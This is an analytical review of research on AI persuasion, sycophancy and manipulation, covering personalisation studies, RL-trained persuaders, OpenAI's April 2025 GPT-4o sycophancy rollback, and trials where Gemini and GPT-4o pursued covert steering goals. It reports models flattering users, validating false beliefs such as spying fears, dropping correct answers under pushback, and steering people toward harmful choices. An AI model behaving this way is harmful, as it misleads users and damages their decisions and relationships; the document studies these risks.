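Before these large studies, two research teams had reached opposite conclusions about whether AI persuades better when it tailors messages to the recipient. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 write advertisements and political appeals for different personalities, such as separate iPhone advertisements for extraverts and reserved people. Participants tended to prefer messages that matched their own traits, although this didn't hold for every trait. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 tailor political messages to people's demographic details and found that this made the messages no more persuasive.

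Sandra Matz and Jacob Teeny responded that GPT-4 had barely tailored the messages, and that demographic details are a poor substitute for psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted the first point but disputed the second, arguing that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes and are what campaigns actually know about voters. They added that their study, unlike several that Teeny and Matz cited, had measured attitude change.

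The choice of outcome seems to explain a good part of the disagreement. In Matz and colleagues' most carefully controlled experiment, each participant saw one iPhone advertisement and one political speech. People gave matching messages higher ratings, but were not significantly more willing to pay for the phone or donate to the politician. In two earlier experiments, each person judged several messages in a row, and matching sometimes raised the amount they said they would pay or donate. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also found an advantage for advertisements that matched people's personalities, but it was again an advantage in how persuasive people considered them.

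The studies also differ in what they compared tailored messages with. Many of the comparisons by Matz and colleagues were between a message written for a person's own type and one written for the opposite type. This could exaggerate the benefit of tailoring, because a matched message can beat a mismatched one without being any better than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), correctly tailored donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of two studies, while wrongly tailored appeals consistently did worst.

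*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) fits less well with the claim that demographic data is too crude. In the study, people debated either GPT-4 or another person, and their opinions were measured before and after. When GPT-4 received six facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent agreed with it more after the debate were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no significant advantage over a human. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts was only just significant (p = 0.04), with 150 debates in each condition.

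The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues was far larger and used richer data, including the reasons people gave for their initial opinions. None of its three forms of personalisation added as much as one point. But participants revealed a lot about themselves in conversation, so even the models without personal data could adapt to them. The study measured only what the extra data added to this adaptation.

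Message length may also help reconcile the findings. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so its choice of argument mattered a great deal. A model that makes 25 claims can cover most of the arguments that might appeal to a listener, so it needs to know less about that listener. An experiment that varied both message length and access to personal data could test this. None of these studies combined personality data with a before-and-after measure of attitudes, so the strongest form of Matz and Teeny's argument remains untested.

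### Persuaders with a model of the listener

A persuader can also try to work out what a listener believes during a conversation. Psychologists call the ability to infer other people's beliefs and wishes theory of mind. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) built a rough version of it into a small language model. Before each message, the persuader lists three likely objections to its claim. A separate classifier estimates from the conversation how strongly the listener agrees with each objection, and the persuader receives these estimates as it plans its argument.

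The researchers then trained the persuader by reinforcement learning. If $S$ is the listener's agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, a message that raises it earns

$$r=\frac{S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}}}{1-S_{\text{before}}}$$

This is the share of the remaining distance to full agreement that the message closes. Raising agreement from 0.40 to 0.55 earns 0.25.

All the listeners were language models. The table shows how many points their agreement rose on average across three sets of topics.

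| Persuader | Listener used in training | New listener: Llama 3.1 | New listener: Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no persuasion training | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 |
| Small Qwen model, no persuasion training | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| The same, with a model of the listener | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |

Modelling the listener's beliefs clearly helped when the listener was the one used in training. The estimates of agreement were needed, because a version trained with the list of objections alone reached only 11.9 points. Replacing the estimates with the listener's true answers added almost nothing, so the classifier was accurate enough. Giving the same information to the untrained Qwen model didn't help at all, so the persuader learned to use it only when training rewarded the result.

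The advantage was less reliable with new listeners. Against Llama 3.1, the Qwen persuader did slightly worse with the listener model than without it, and against Phi-4 it barely beat the model with no persuasion training. A second persuader, based on Llama, gained about five points against the listener used in training but only one or two against the other two. As with the adversaries trained on human choice, part of what the persuader learned was specific to the simulation.

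Even so, its tactics weren't especially sinister. The trained persuader made more use of common ground, concessions and answers to objections it expected, and less of rhetoric and social pressure. This may reflect what works on language models rather than people. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which tests on simulated users predicted that a personalised chatbot would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but real people's behaviour didn't change significantly compared with a chatbot that wasn't personalised.

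Han, Liu and You checked their measure against human judgement. People read 100 of the conversations and guessed the listener's final opinion, and their guesses matched the listener's report 78% of the time. This suggests that the listener's reports were consistent with its replies, but not that the same arguments would have persuaded a person.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning also made a small model more persuasive to a simulated listener, though not as persuasive as the leading models. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) describes a persuader that estimates what the listener wants, then what they believe, and then selects a strategy. Researchers could test the strategic version of mind-hacking directly by giving half of a group of real listeners this kind of persuader and the other half the same persuader without those estimates.

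### Changing a belief and winning approval

A system that is good at changing beliefs won't necessarily win high ratings. Suppose someone thinks that muscle turns into fat without exercise. A reply that agrees may please them, but it doesn't change their belief, so training for belief change would give it no reward. A reply that convinces them otherwise would earn a high reward, but the person might rate it poorly.

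According to the covariance formula for RLHF, weak optimisation pressure changes the average shift in users' beliefs by about $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(b,r)$, where $b(y)$ is how far response $y$ moves the user's belief and $r(y)$ is the approval it receives. Training for approval therefore makes a model more persuasive if its more persuasive replies already tend to get better ratings, and less persuasive if users resent having their minds changed.

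Gaining approval is most like persuading someone when they are rating whether a claim is true. An evaluator judging whether an answer is correct will approve it if the argument convinces them, which is why Wen and colleagues could use approval to measure misleading answers. Similarly, a customer who rates a shopping assistant before the product arrives will approve of it if its claims convince them.

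Persuasion and approval can also coincide in political conversations, at least when people have agreed to hear an argument. In the 2026 experiments, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger than the canvassers' and found the AI more enjoyable and empathetic. Limiting the speed and length of the AI's replies made it less persuasive and lowered its ratings by about 12 points for argument strength and 6 for enjoyment. But participants gave these ratings after the AI had tried to persuade them, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may have judged it more kindly because it had convinced them.

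A chatbot's warmth alone seems to be a poor predictor of how much it influences people. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that, in conversations about giving to charity, changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected how much people trusted it and how empathetic it seemed, but had no consistent effect on donations. A company that trained a chatbot on ratings of such conversations could make it more likeable without increasing donations.

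## Flattery in deployed assistants

Researchers decided what the models should argue for in the persuasion experiments, but in products, a company's ordinary decisions about training and testing determine which behaviour earns a reward. The best-documented example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users.

### The GPT-4o update

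OpenAI explained the update in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April 2025 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a case in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

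OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, among other things. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

Adding a reward signal can reverse a model's behaviour even if the old signals stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering reply scores one point lower than a frank one on the existing reward and two points higher on users' thumbs ratings. Training on the existing reward alone makes flattery rarer. Adding the ratings makes it more common only if they count for more than half as much as the existing reward, because the flattering reply then scores higher overall.

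Three of OpenAI's checks before release could have caught the problem. Results from its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Expert testers chatted with the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off or were concerned about its tone, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

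The A/B test and the new reward both measured whether users liked the replies, so the test was not an independent check on the reward. If users' ratings favour flattery, a flattering model earns more reward in training and also does better in the test.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

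OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to testers' impressions. It would also treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It was revising its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction, but did not say it would stop training on thumbs ratings.

OpenAI knew first-hand what it had changed, what its tests had found and when it had reversed the update, but its account of the cause is less certain. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, it gave an "early assessment" that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model more sycophantic when combined. It believed that they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from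 users had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

This explanation fits the mathematics of RLHF, in which the sign of the reward gap determines whether training makes a model more sycophantic. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs signal and compare the two models, but it reported no such comparison.

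### How often models side with the user

The withdrawn update was an extreme case of a general tendency to flatter. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The version of GPT-4o in the study dated from November 2024, before the update.

"Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence" reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, by which it means 49 percentage points. The clearest comparison uses 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer. Of the human answers that took an explicit position on what the person had done or planned to do, 39% affirmed it. In the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models' rates range from 77% to 94% and average 87%,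 which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. A rate 49% higher than the human one would be only 58%.

Most answers took no explicit position, so these rates leave them out. The counts in the preprint also allow a comparison across all answers:

| Response to the user's action | Humans | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly affirmed it | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly declined to affirm it | 19% | 3% |
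| Took no explicit position | 68% | 72% |

The models affirmed users about twice as often as humans did, but the larger difference was that the models hardly ever told users they were wrong. The human answers were top-voted Reddit comments and replies from professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than a friend.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. This figure is harder to interpret, because a model that answered at random would score about the same. Posts where the community had cleared the writer would help tell the two apart, since a sycophantic model should side with those writers too and a random one would side with only half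 of them, but the 51% doesn't include such posts.

The last test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when one sent some documents. When models took an explicit position, they affirmed the action 47% of the time on average. The rates ranged from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for a DeepSeek model.

### What siding with users does to them

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes where the Reddit community had judged the writer to be wrong. In one dispute, a man told his parents and siblings at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage, and the sister-in-law found out. Participants read a reply that either sided with the writer or agreed with the community.

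In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified, and to be polite and empathetic in both cases. They told participants about this only afterwards.

Participants who received the flattering version felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.0 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

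Knowing that the reply came from an AI didn't protect participants. In the second experiment, the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Those participants trusted the reply more and rated it higher, but the reply didn't influence their judgement significantly more than when it was labelled as AI. A warm, chatty style made no significant difference to participants' judgement either.

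Participants nevertheless rated the flattering version's quality 9–15% higher and generally trusted it more. In the live chats, they were also 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition. The alternative to flattery was a chatbot that treated the user's behaviour as "morally unacceptable", so the difference between the groups could come from flattery making people more certain, criticism making them less certain, or both. People's preference for support over condemnation is also unsurprising. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so a neutral condition would be difficult to design.

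The imagined disputes are better evidence that flattery misled people, because many outsiders had already judged the writer wrong. The real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous and the researchers heard only one side, so some of those participants may have been right not to apologise.

### Why approval is a poor alarm

In these experiments, people gave higher ratings to the chatbot version that made them less willing to repair a relationship, so a company could not use falling ratings as a warning of this harm. A company that chose between the two versions by user satisfaction would release the more harmful one. A larger A/B test would not help, since it would only measure the same preference more precisely. The live experiment, with about 400 people in each group, was already large enough to detect that preference.

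One reason is that the reply influences the person who rates it. If a chatbot has just convinced someone that they were right, they will tend to see its reply as accurate. In the live experiment, 7% of participants who talked to the flattering chatbot described it as objective or unbiased in their written comments, as did 8% of those who talked to the critical one. The difference would probably be larger if people could easily detect flattery.

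Another reason is that part of the harm falls on people who never rate the assistant. If a user decides not to apologise to a friend, the friend is harmed too, but the company receives only the user's thumbs-up.

Users did complain about the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI reversed it within days. People can evidently notice flattery when there is enough of it, and developers can learn from written complaints what is wrong, which they can't learn from a thumbs-up total. But milder flattery may not prompt complaints. The GPT-4o version from November 2024 already affirmed users in 91% of the advice answers that took an explicit position.

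### How users rate conversations that put them at risk

Researchers can use Anthropic's records of real conversations to check whether people also rate harmful replies highly outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot. Mrinank Sharma, who led the study, also led the 2023 research on whether human ratings favour sycophancy.

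The study looks for what it calls disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. Because a transcript rarely shows a person's values or what they did next, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user who asks Claude to decide whether they are a good person risks adopting its judgement in place of their own, even if the answer happens to suit them.

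To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe, and other steps grouped similar conversations and summarised them. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a fairly loose standard, since it counts a "moderate" rating and a "severe" one as agreement.

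Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe form, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

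The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a false belief and acted on it or otherwise shown its effects. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that they seemed to recognise as contrary to their values. The true rates are probably higher, because people may not return to a chatbot to report what happened.

Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by flattering them, and rarely by making things up outright. In some conversations, users described ordinary events such as technical glitches as evidence that people were spying on them, and Claude emphatically confirmed it. Users typically asked for this validation and built on it, so their claims became more elaborate during the conversation.

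Sharma and colleagues took the ratings from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs of actions or moral judgements against the user's own values | Well below average |

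Some users in the last group had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, then came back to say they regretted it and that the words hadn't felt like their own. Most people who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret. They still believed it, so they had no reason to give a thumbs-down.

The low ratings after regretted actions are less informative than they look, because the researchers identified these conversations partly by expressions of regret, which was bound to overrepresent unhappy users. The study also didn't follow the same people from their first reaction to their later one. In a shopping experiment, human participants became less satisfied once they learned what they had bought, which is better evidence that approval can reverse after people discover the consequences.

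The high ratings also call for some caution, because each one applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. But the pattern held in every subject area, so the explanation isn't just that people rate relationship advice more generously than computer code.

A further test suggests that a developer doesn't have to pass this bias on to its models. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 invented conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. They then generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected among them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so such a reward model would not make the problem much worse but would not correct it either. The AI grader in this test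 sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference.

### Newer models

Whether a newer model is less sycophantic than its predecessor can depend on the questions. Counts in Cheng and colleagues' preprint show that GPT-5 explicitly affirmed harmful actions in 4% of all its answers, down from 15% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. On ordinary advice questions, however, explicit affirmation rose from 19% to 39%. That increase isn't necessarily a worse result, because affirming someone's ordinary plans is often reasonable.

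Among Claude conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase was gradual, and signs of user vulnerability also rose. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable users may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations from a change in the models.

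Sycophancy also appears when a user objects to an answer. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models to judge whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Whatever the model answered, a scripted user disagreed and asked it to reconsider. The models changed 16–34% of their answers. They changed 4–11% when the user only asked "Are you sure?"

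On average, 19% of all judgements changed from right to wrong after the objection, and 6% changed from wrong to right. Accuracy should therefore have fallen by about 13 points, but the reported fall is 6 points, from 60% to 54%. Jittham measured the starting accuracy in a separate run, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The task was also so hard that the models started not far above chance. A model with little confidence in its answer might reasonably defer to someone who disagrees, so the results may overstate how readily models abandon answers they have good reason to believe.

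Jittham's paper appeared in August 2026, but Jittham tested models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Cheng and colleagues tested their models between March and August 2025. The results therefore don't establish how sycophantic the leading models were by late 2026, but they provide a baseline. Running the same prompts on newer models would show whether the changes that companies promised after the GPT-4o update have worked.

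### Pleasant answers or exploited weaknesses

One innocent explanation for much of this is that people rate agreeable text highly because it is pleasant to read, and often because the agreement is justified. Many users who ask about a conflict have done nothing wrong, and some want comfort more than analysis. A model that learns to be supportive from such ratings has learned something true about what people want. On this view, flattery is a matter of taste, and the GPT-4o update merely flattered too much.

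A reply counts as exploitation only if it wins approval through a weakness in the user's judgement. One test is whether the user would still approve if they knew what the reply had left out. In the live experiment, the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in less than 10% of its messages, far less often than the critical chatbot. Leaving it out exploits users who approve partly because they forget that the other person might have a reasonable complaint, but not users who had already considered the other side and just wanted support.

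Researchers could test this by having people rate a reply, then showing them the other person's account of the conflict and asking them to rate it again. If ratings of the flattering replies fell much more than ratings of the frank ones, that would support the exploitation explanation. If neither changed, people would seem to value the support for its own sake.

Existing evidence points to some of each. The innocent explanation probably accounts for most of the high ratings, since most agreeable replies do no obvious harm. It is much less convincing for users who gave a thumbs-up after Claude agreed that people were spying on them. These users presumably want to know whether they are in danger, and they approve because they mistakenly think they have found out. The regretted messages are also hard to explain as a matter of taste, because the users later rejected them.

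Justified support and harmful validation both raise a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training would reinforce both unless another signal penalized harmful validation. OpenAI's main reward signal apparently did so until the April update weakened it.

None of these cases is evidence that a model planned to exploit anyone. A change in the reward is enough to explain the GPT-4o update, because it would have made flattering replies more common whether or not the model predicted their effect on users. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, the chatbot flattered people because the researchers had instructed it to. The Claude study examined transcripts, not the model's internal workings, and the users in its most worrying conversations were usually asking for validation. A model that had only learned to go along with what users seemed to want would have produced much the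 same text.

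## Human trials that measure manipulation

Records of real conversations show what a chatbot wrote and how the user rated it, but not what the user would have believed or done otherwise. Measuring that requires an experiment with a comparison group. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

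### One session, from first rating to last dollar

In the finance study, the researchers tell an American participant that she is testing an AI investment platform. She reads short descriptions of two invented funds, one stable and one risky but potentially more profitable. She then divides an imaginary $1,000 between them, aiming for the highest profit over five years. Suppose she puts 70% in the stable fund.

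Next she discusses the choice with Gemini for at least five exchanges. She doesn't know that the researchers have instructed it to move her towards the risky fund. Afterwards she divides the money again, and the platform locks her decision. If more than half is now in the risky fund, the researchers count her as having changed sides. If she had started with more than half in the risky fund, they would have counted her view as strengthened only if she moved at least half of the remaining distance to 100%, for example from 60% to 80%.

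She then gets two offers, which test whether she will act on her decision. The first is a meeting with a professional adviser about applying the strategy to her own finances. The second is an extra dollar, which she can keep or invest in the mix she has chosen. She reads in the instructions that a replay of past markets will double an invested dollar, leave it unchanged or halve it. There is no replay, and she learns this in a debriefing at the end.

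The other studies followed the same pattern. In the policy studies, the model argued for or against a proposal, such as work requirements for Medicaid in the US or cash payments in place of farm subsidies in India. Participants could then sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a non-profit that the researchers had invented. In the health studies, people chose between two fictitious supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply.

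### Tactics, a covert goal or a set of cards

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering.** The model received a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics to achieve it.
- **Non-explicit steering.** The model received a covert goal but no tactics. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
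- **Cards.** There was no AI. Participants turned over cards with short arguments or reviews.

The cards were one-sided too. In the finance study, three of them praised one fund and three criticised the other. The trials therefore measure how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading material. Every model that participants talked to had a covert goal, so the trials can't separate the effect of the goal from the effect of talking to an AI.

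### Effects by subject

The counts in the paper's appendix give the following shares. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 56%* | 55%* | 47% |
| Policy: changed sides | 49%* | 46%* | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40%* | 39%* | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
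| Finance: view strengthened | 49%* | 42%* | 17% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65%* | 62%* | 35% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 62%* | 60%* | 52% |
| Health: view strengthened | 59% | 50%* | 58% |
| Health: changed sides | 55%* | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The model had its largest effects in finance, where explicit steering made the odds of changing sides 3.4 times as high as with the cards. In every subject, it affected behaviour less than beliefs. Its clearest effect on behaviour was on investing the bonus, but people invested in whatever mix they had settled on, so the result may partly reflect greater confidence after a long discussion.

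In health, the model with only a covert goal did worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health made it duller, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject. But the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. With explicit steering, the model changed more people's minds in health (55%) than in policy (49%), but its advantage over the cards was smaller in health. A ranking of subjects by risk would therefore depend on the choice of control.

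### Effects by country

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. British and American participants differed from each other in five of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to sign, seek advice or pay, but less likely to strengthen their views. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate.

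These comparisons pool the three conditions, so they show that people in different countries change their minds and spend their bonuses at different rates, but not that the AI has more influence in one country than in another. The policies also differed between countries, and the Indian bonus of 180 rupees was worth less than the American one. The results are still a good reason to test in more than one country.

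### Three times the tactics, much the same effect

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model check every reply in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, sowing doubt about the person's sources of information, sowing doubt about their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

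At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% with only a covert goal. These are shares of replies, so the share of people who encountered a cue was larger. If cues appeared independently, 84% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one under explicit steering, and 37% would with only a covert goal. Cues probably cluster within conversations, which would lower both figures.

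Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues, but the two versions of the model had similar effects on policy views. They changed the minds of 49% and 46% of participants who initially disagreed, and donations were almost identical. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity doesn't consistently predict efficacy, so developers should measure both.

The tactics may still have had an effect. Explicit steering was at least slightly ahead on all 12 outcomes in the table, and significantly ahead on three, one in finance and two in health. The researchers didn't measure cues in those two subjects, so nobody knows whether the tactics explain the difference. In policy, the margin of error on the difference in changed minds is about six percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

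People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't adjust them for the number of tests. A model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, in which case guilt would look ineffective even if it helped persuade them.

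The simplest explanation for the similar effects is that both versions could also use ordinary arguments. These arguments probably produced most of the effect, as facts seem to have done in the large experiments on political persuasion.

### What a transcript can't show

A developer who only reads transcripts can measure propensity, the proxy for process harm, but can't infer much from a low rate of cues about how much a model influences its users. In the policy studies, such a test would have rated one version more than three times as manipulative as the other, though both changed people's minds at similar rates.

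This kind of test also finds only the cues on its list. The eight cues don't include flattery or leaving out inconvenient facts, though the chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings relied heavily on both. A model trained for approval could therefore score well on this test and still do what the mind-hacking hypothesis predicts.

User ratings wouldn't have helped either. In policy, participants rated the model's helpfulness at 4.25 out of 5 with only a covert goal and 4.24 with explicit steering. They rated the explicitly steered version slightly less balanced, at 3.50 compared with 3.70. In finance and health, participants rated it more helpful than the version with only a covert goal.

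### Limits of the trials

Research ethics required low stakes, so participants risked a few dollars at most. They made decisions about funds and supplements they had never heard of, so they had no experience or loyalty to guide them. The policy studies also barred participants from leaving the browser window, so they couldn't look anything up. People deciding about their own savings would have more reason to be careful and more ways to check. They might also talk to the same assistant for months, which could make them easier to influence.

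The participants were paid crowdworkers who knew they were in a study. Some may have gone along with the model because they thought the researchers wanted them to, although the card condition should have produced some of the same compliance.

The cue rates depend on an AI judge that was right on 95% of clear examples but agreed with human labellers only 57% of the time on a harder set, drawn from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts who reviewed a few of the hard cases agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance would predict, and with the lay labellers slightly less often. The 30.3% and 8.8% rates are therefore rough, but the ratio between them is more reliable because the same judge assessed both conditions.

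The researchers also ran the policy conversations with language models playing the participants. The share of replies with cues rose to 64.5% with explicit steering and 22.3% without, more than twice the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. Harsher prompts may also have contributed, since the researchers had more freedom when no person would see the output. Explicit steering still produced the higher rate, which suggests that simulated users can help compare two versions of a model, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often real users will encounter manipulation.

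The trials gave Gemini a covert aim in a prompt, so they show what it can do with such an aim but not whether training on ratings would give it one. This is their most important limit as evidence for the mind-hacking hypothesis. The closest figure to a spontaneous rate comes from simulated conversations in which the model only had to help the person decide, where manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of replies. Comparing that rate before and after approval training would test the hypothesis more directly.

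### Assistants with a hidden incentive

An earlier and much smaller experiment did include an AI without a covert goal. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss three decisions with GPT-4o. Some participants had financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others had emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product might be cheap at first but commit the buyer to a subscription that exceeded their budget.

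Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. A neutral assistant tried to help them. A manipulative assistant had a hidden incentive. It earned 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third assistant had the same incentive and a list of established psychological tactics.

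| | Neutral | Hidden incentive | Incentive and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for financial decisions, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden incentive. The table's figures match the reported effect size. In both sets of figures, the incentive made harmful choices far more common.

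The list of tactics did not raise the rate of harmful choices, which resembles the DeepMind result. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough on its own. This slightly overstates the finding, because both manipulative assistants also received the participant's personality traits and instructions to consider the associated vulnerabilities. DeepMind's second condition better isolates the effect of a goal.

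The assistant with the list most often used pleasure induction, the researchers' term for tactics that make people feel good. These appeared in 46% of its replies about emotional decisions and 30% of those about financial ones, while guilt trips appeared in 5% and 2%. DeepMind's list of cues includes guilt but not pleasure or charm, so it doesn't cover the tactic this assistant used most.

Between 76% and 87% of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant called it helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral assistant in financial decisions and 87% in emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 13% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had only an incentive, and 29% did when it also had the tactics. Far fewer did in the emotional scenarios. The researchers hadn't asked about motives, so more people may have been suspicious without saying so. Adding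 the tactics seems to have made the financial assistant's manipulation easier to spot but no more effective.

This study also has weaknesses. Participants imagined being someone else and had no money at stake. Each person made three decisions, which the main significance tests appear to treat as independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-values suggest. The effects are large enough that this probably doesn't change the conclusion. Like the DeepMind trials, the study tested a goal that researchers wrote into a prompt.

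### The threshold at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind uses such trials to help decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company added a level for manipulation in September 2025, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. Google DeepMind (2026) linked the Gemini trials to that level when it announced them in March 2026.

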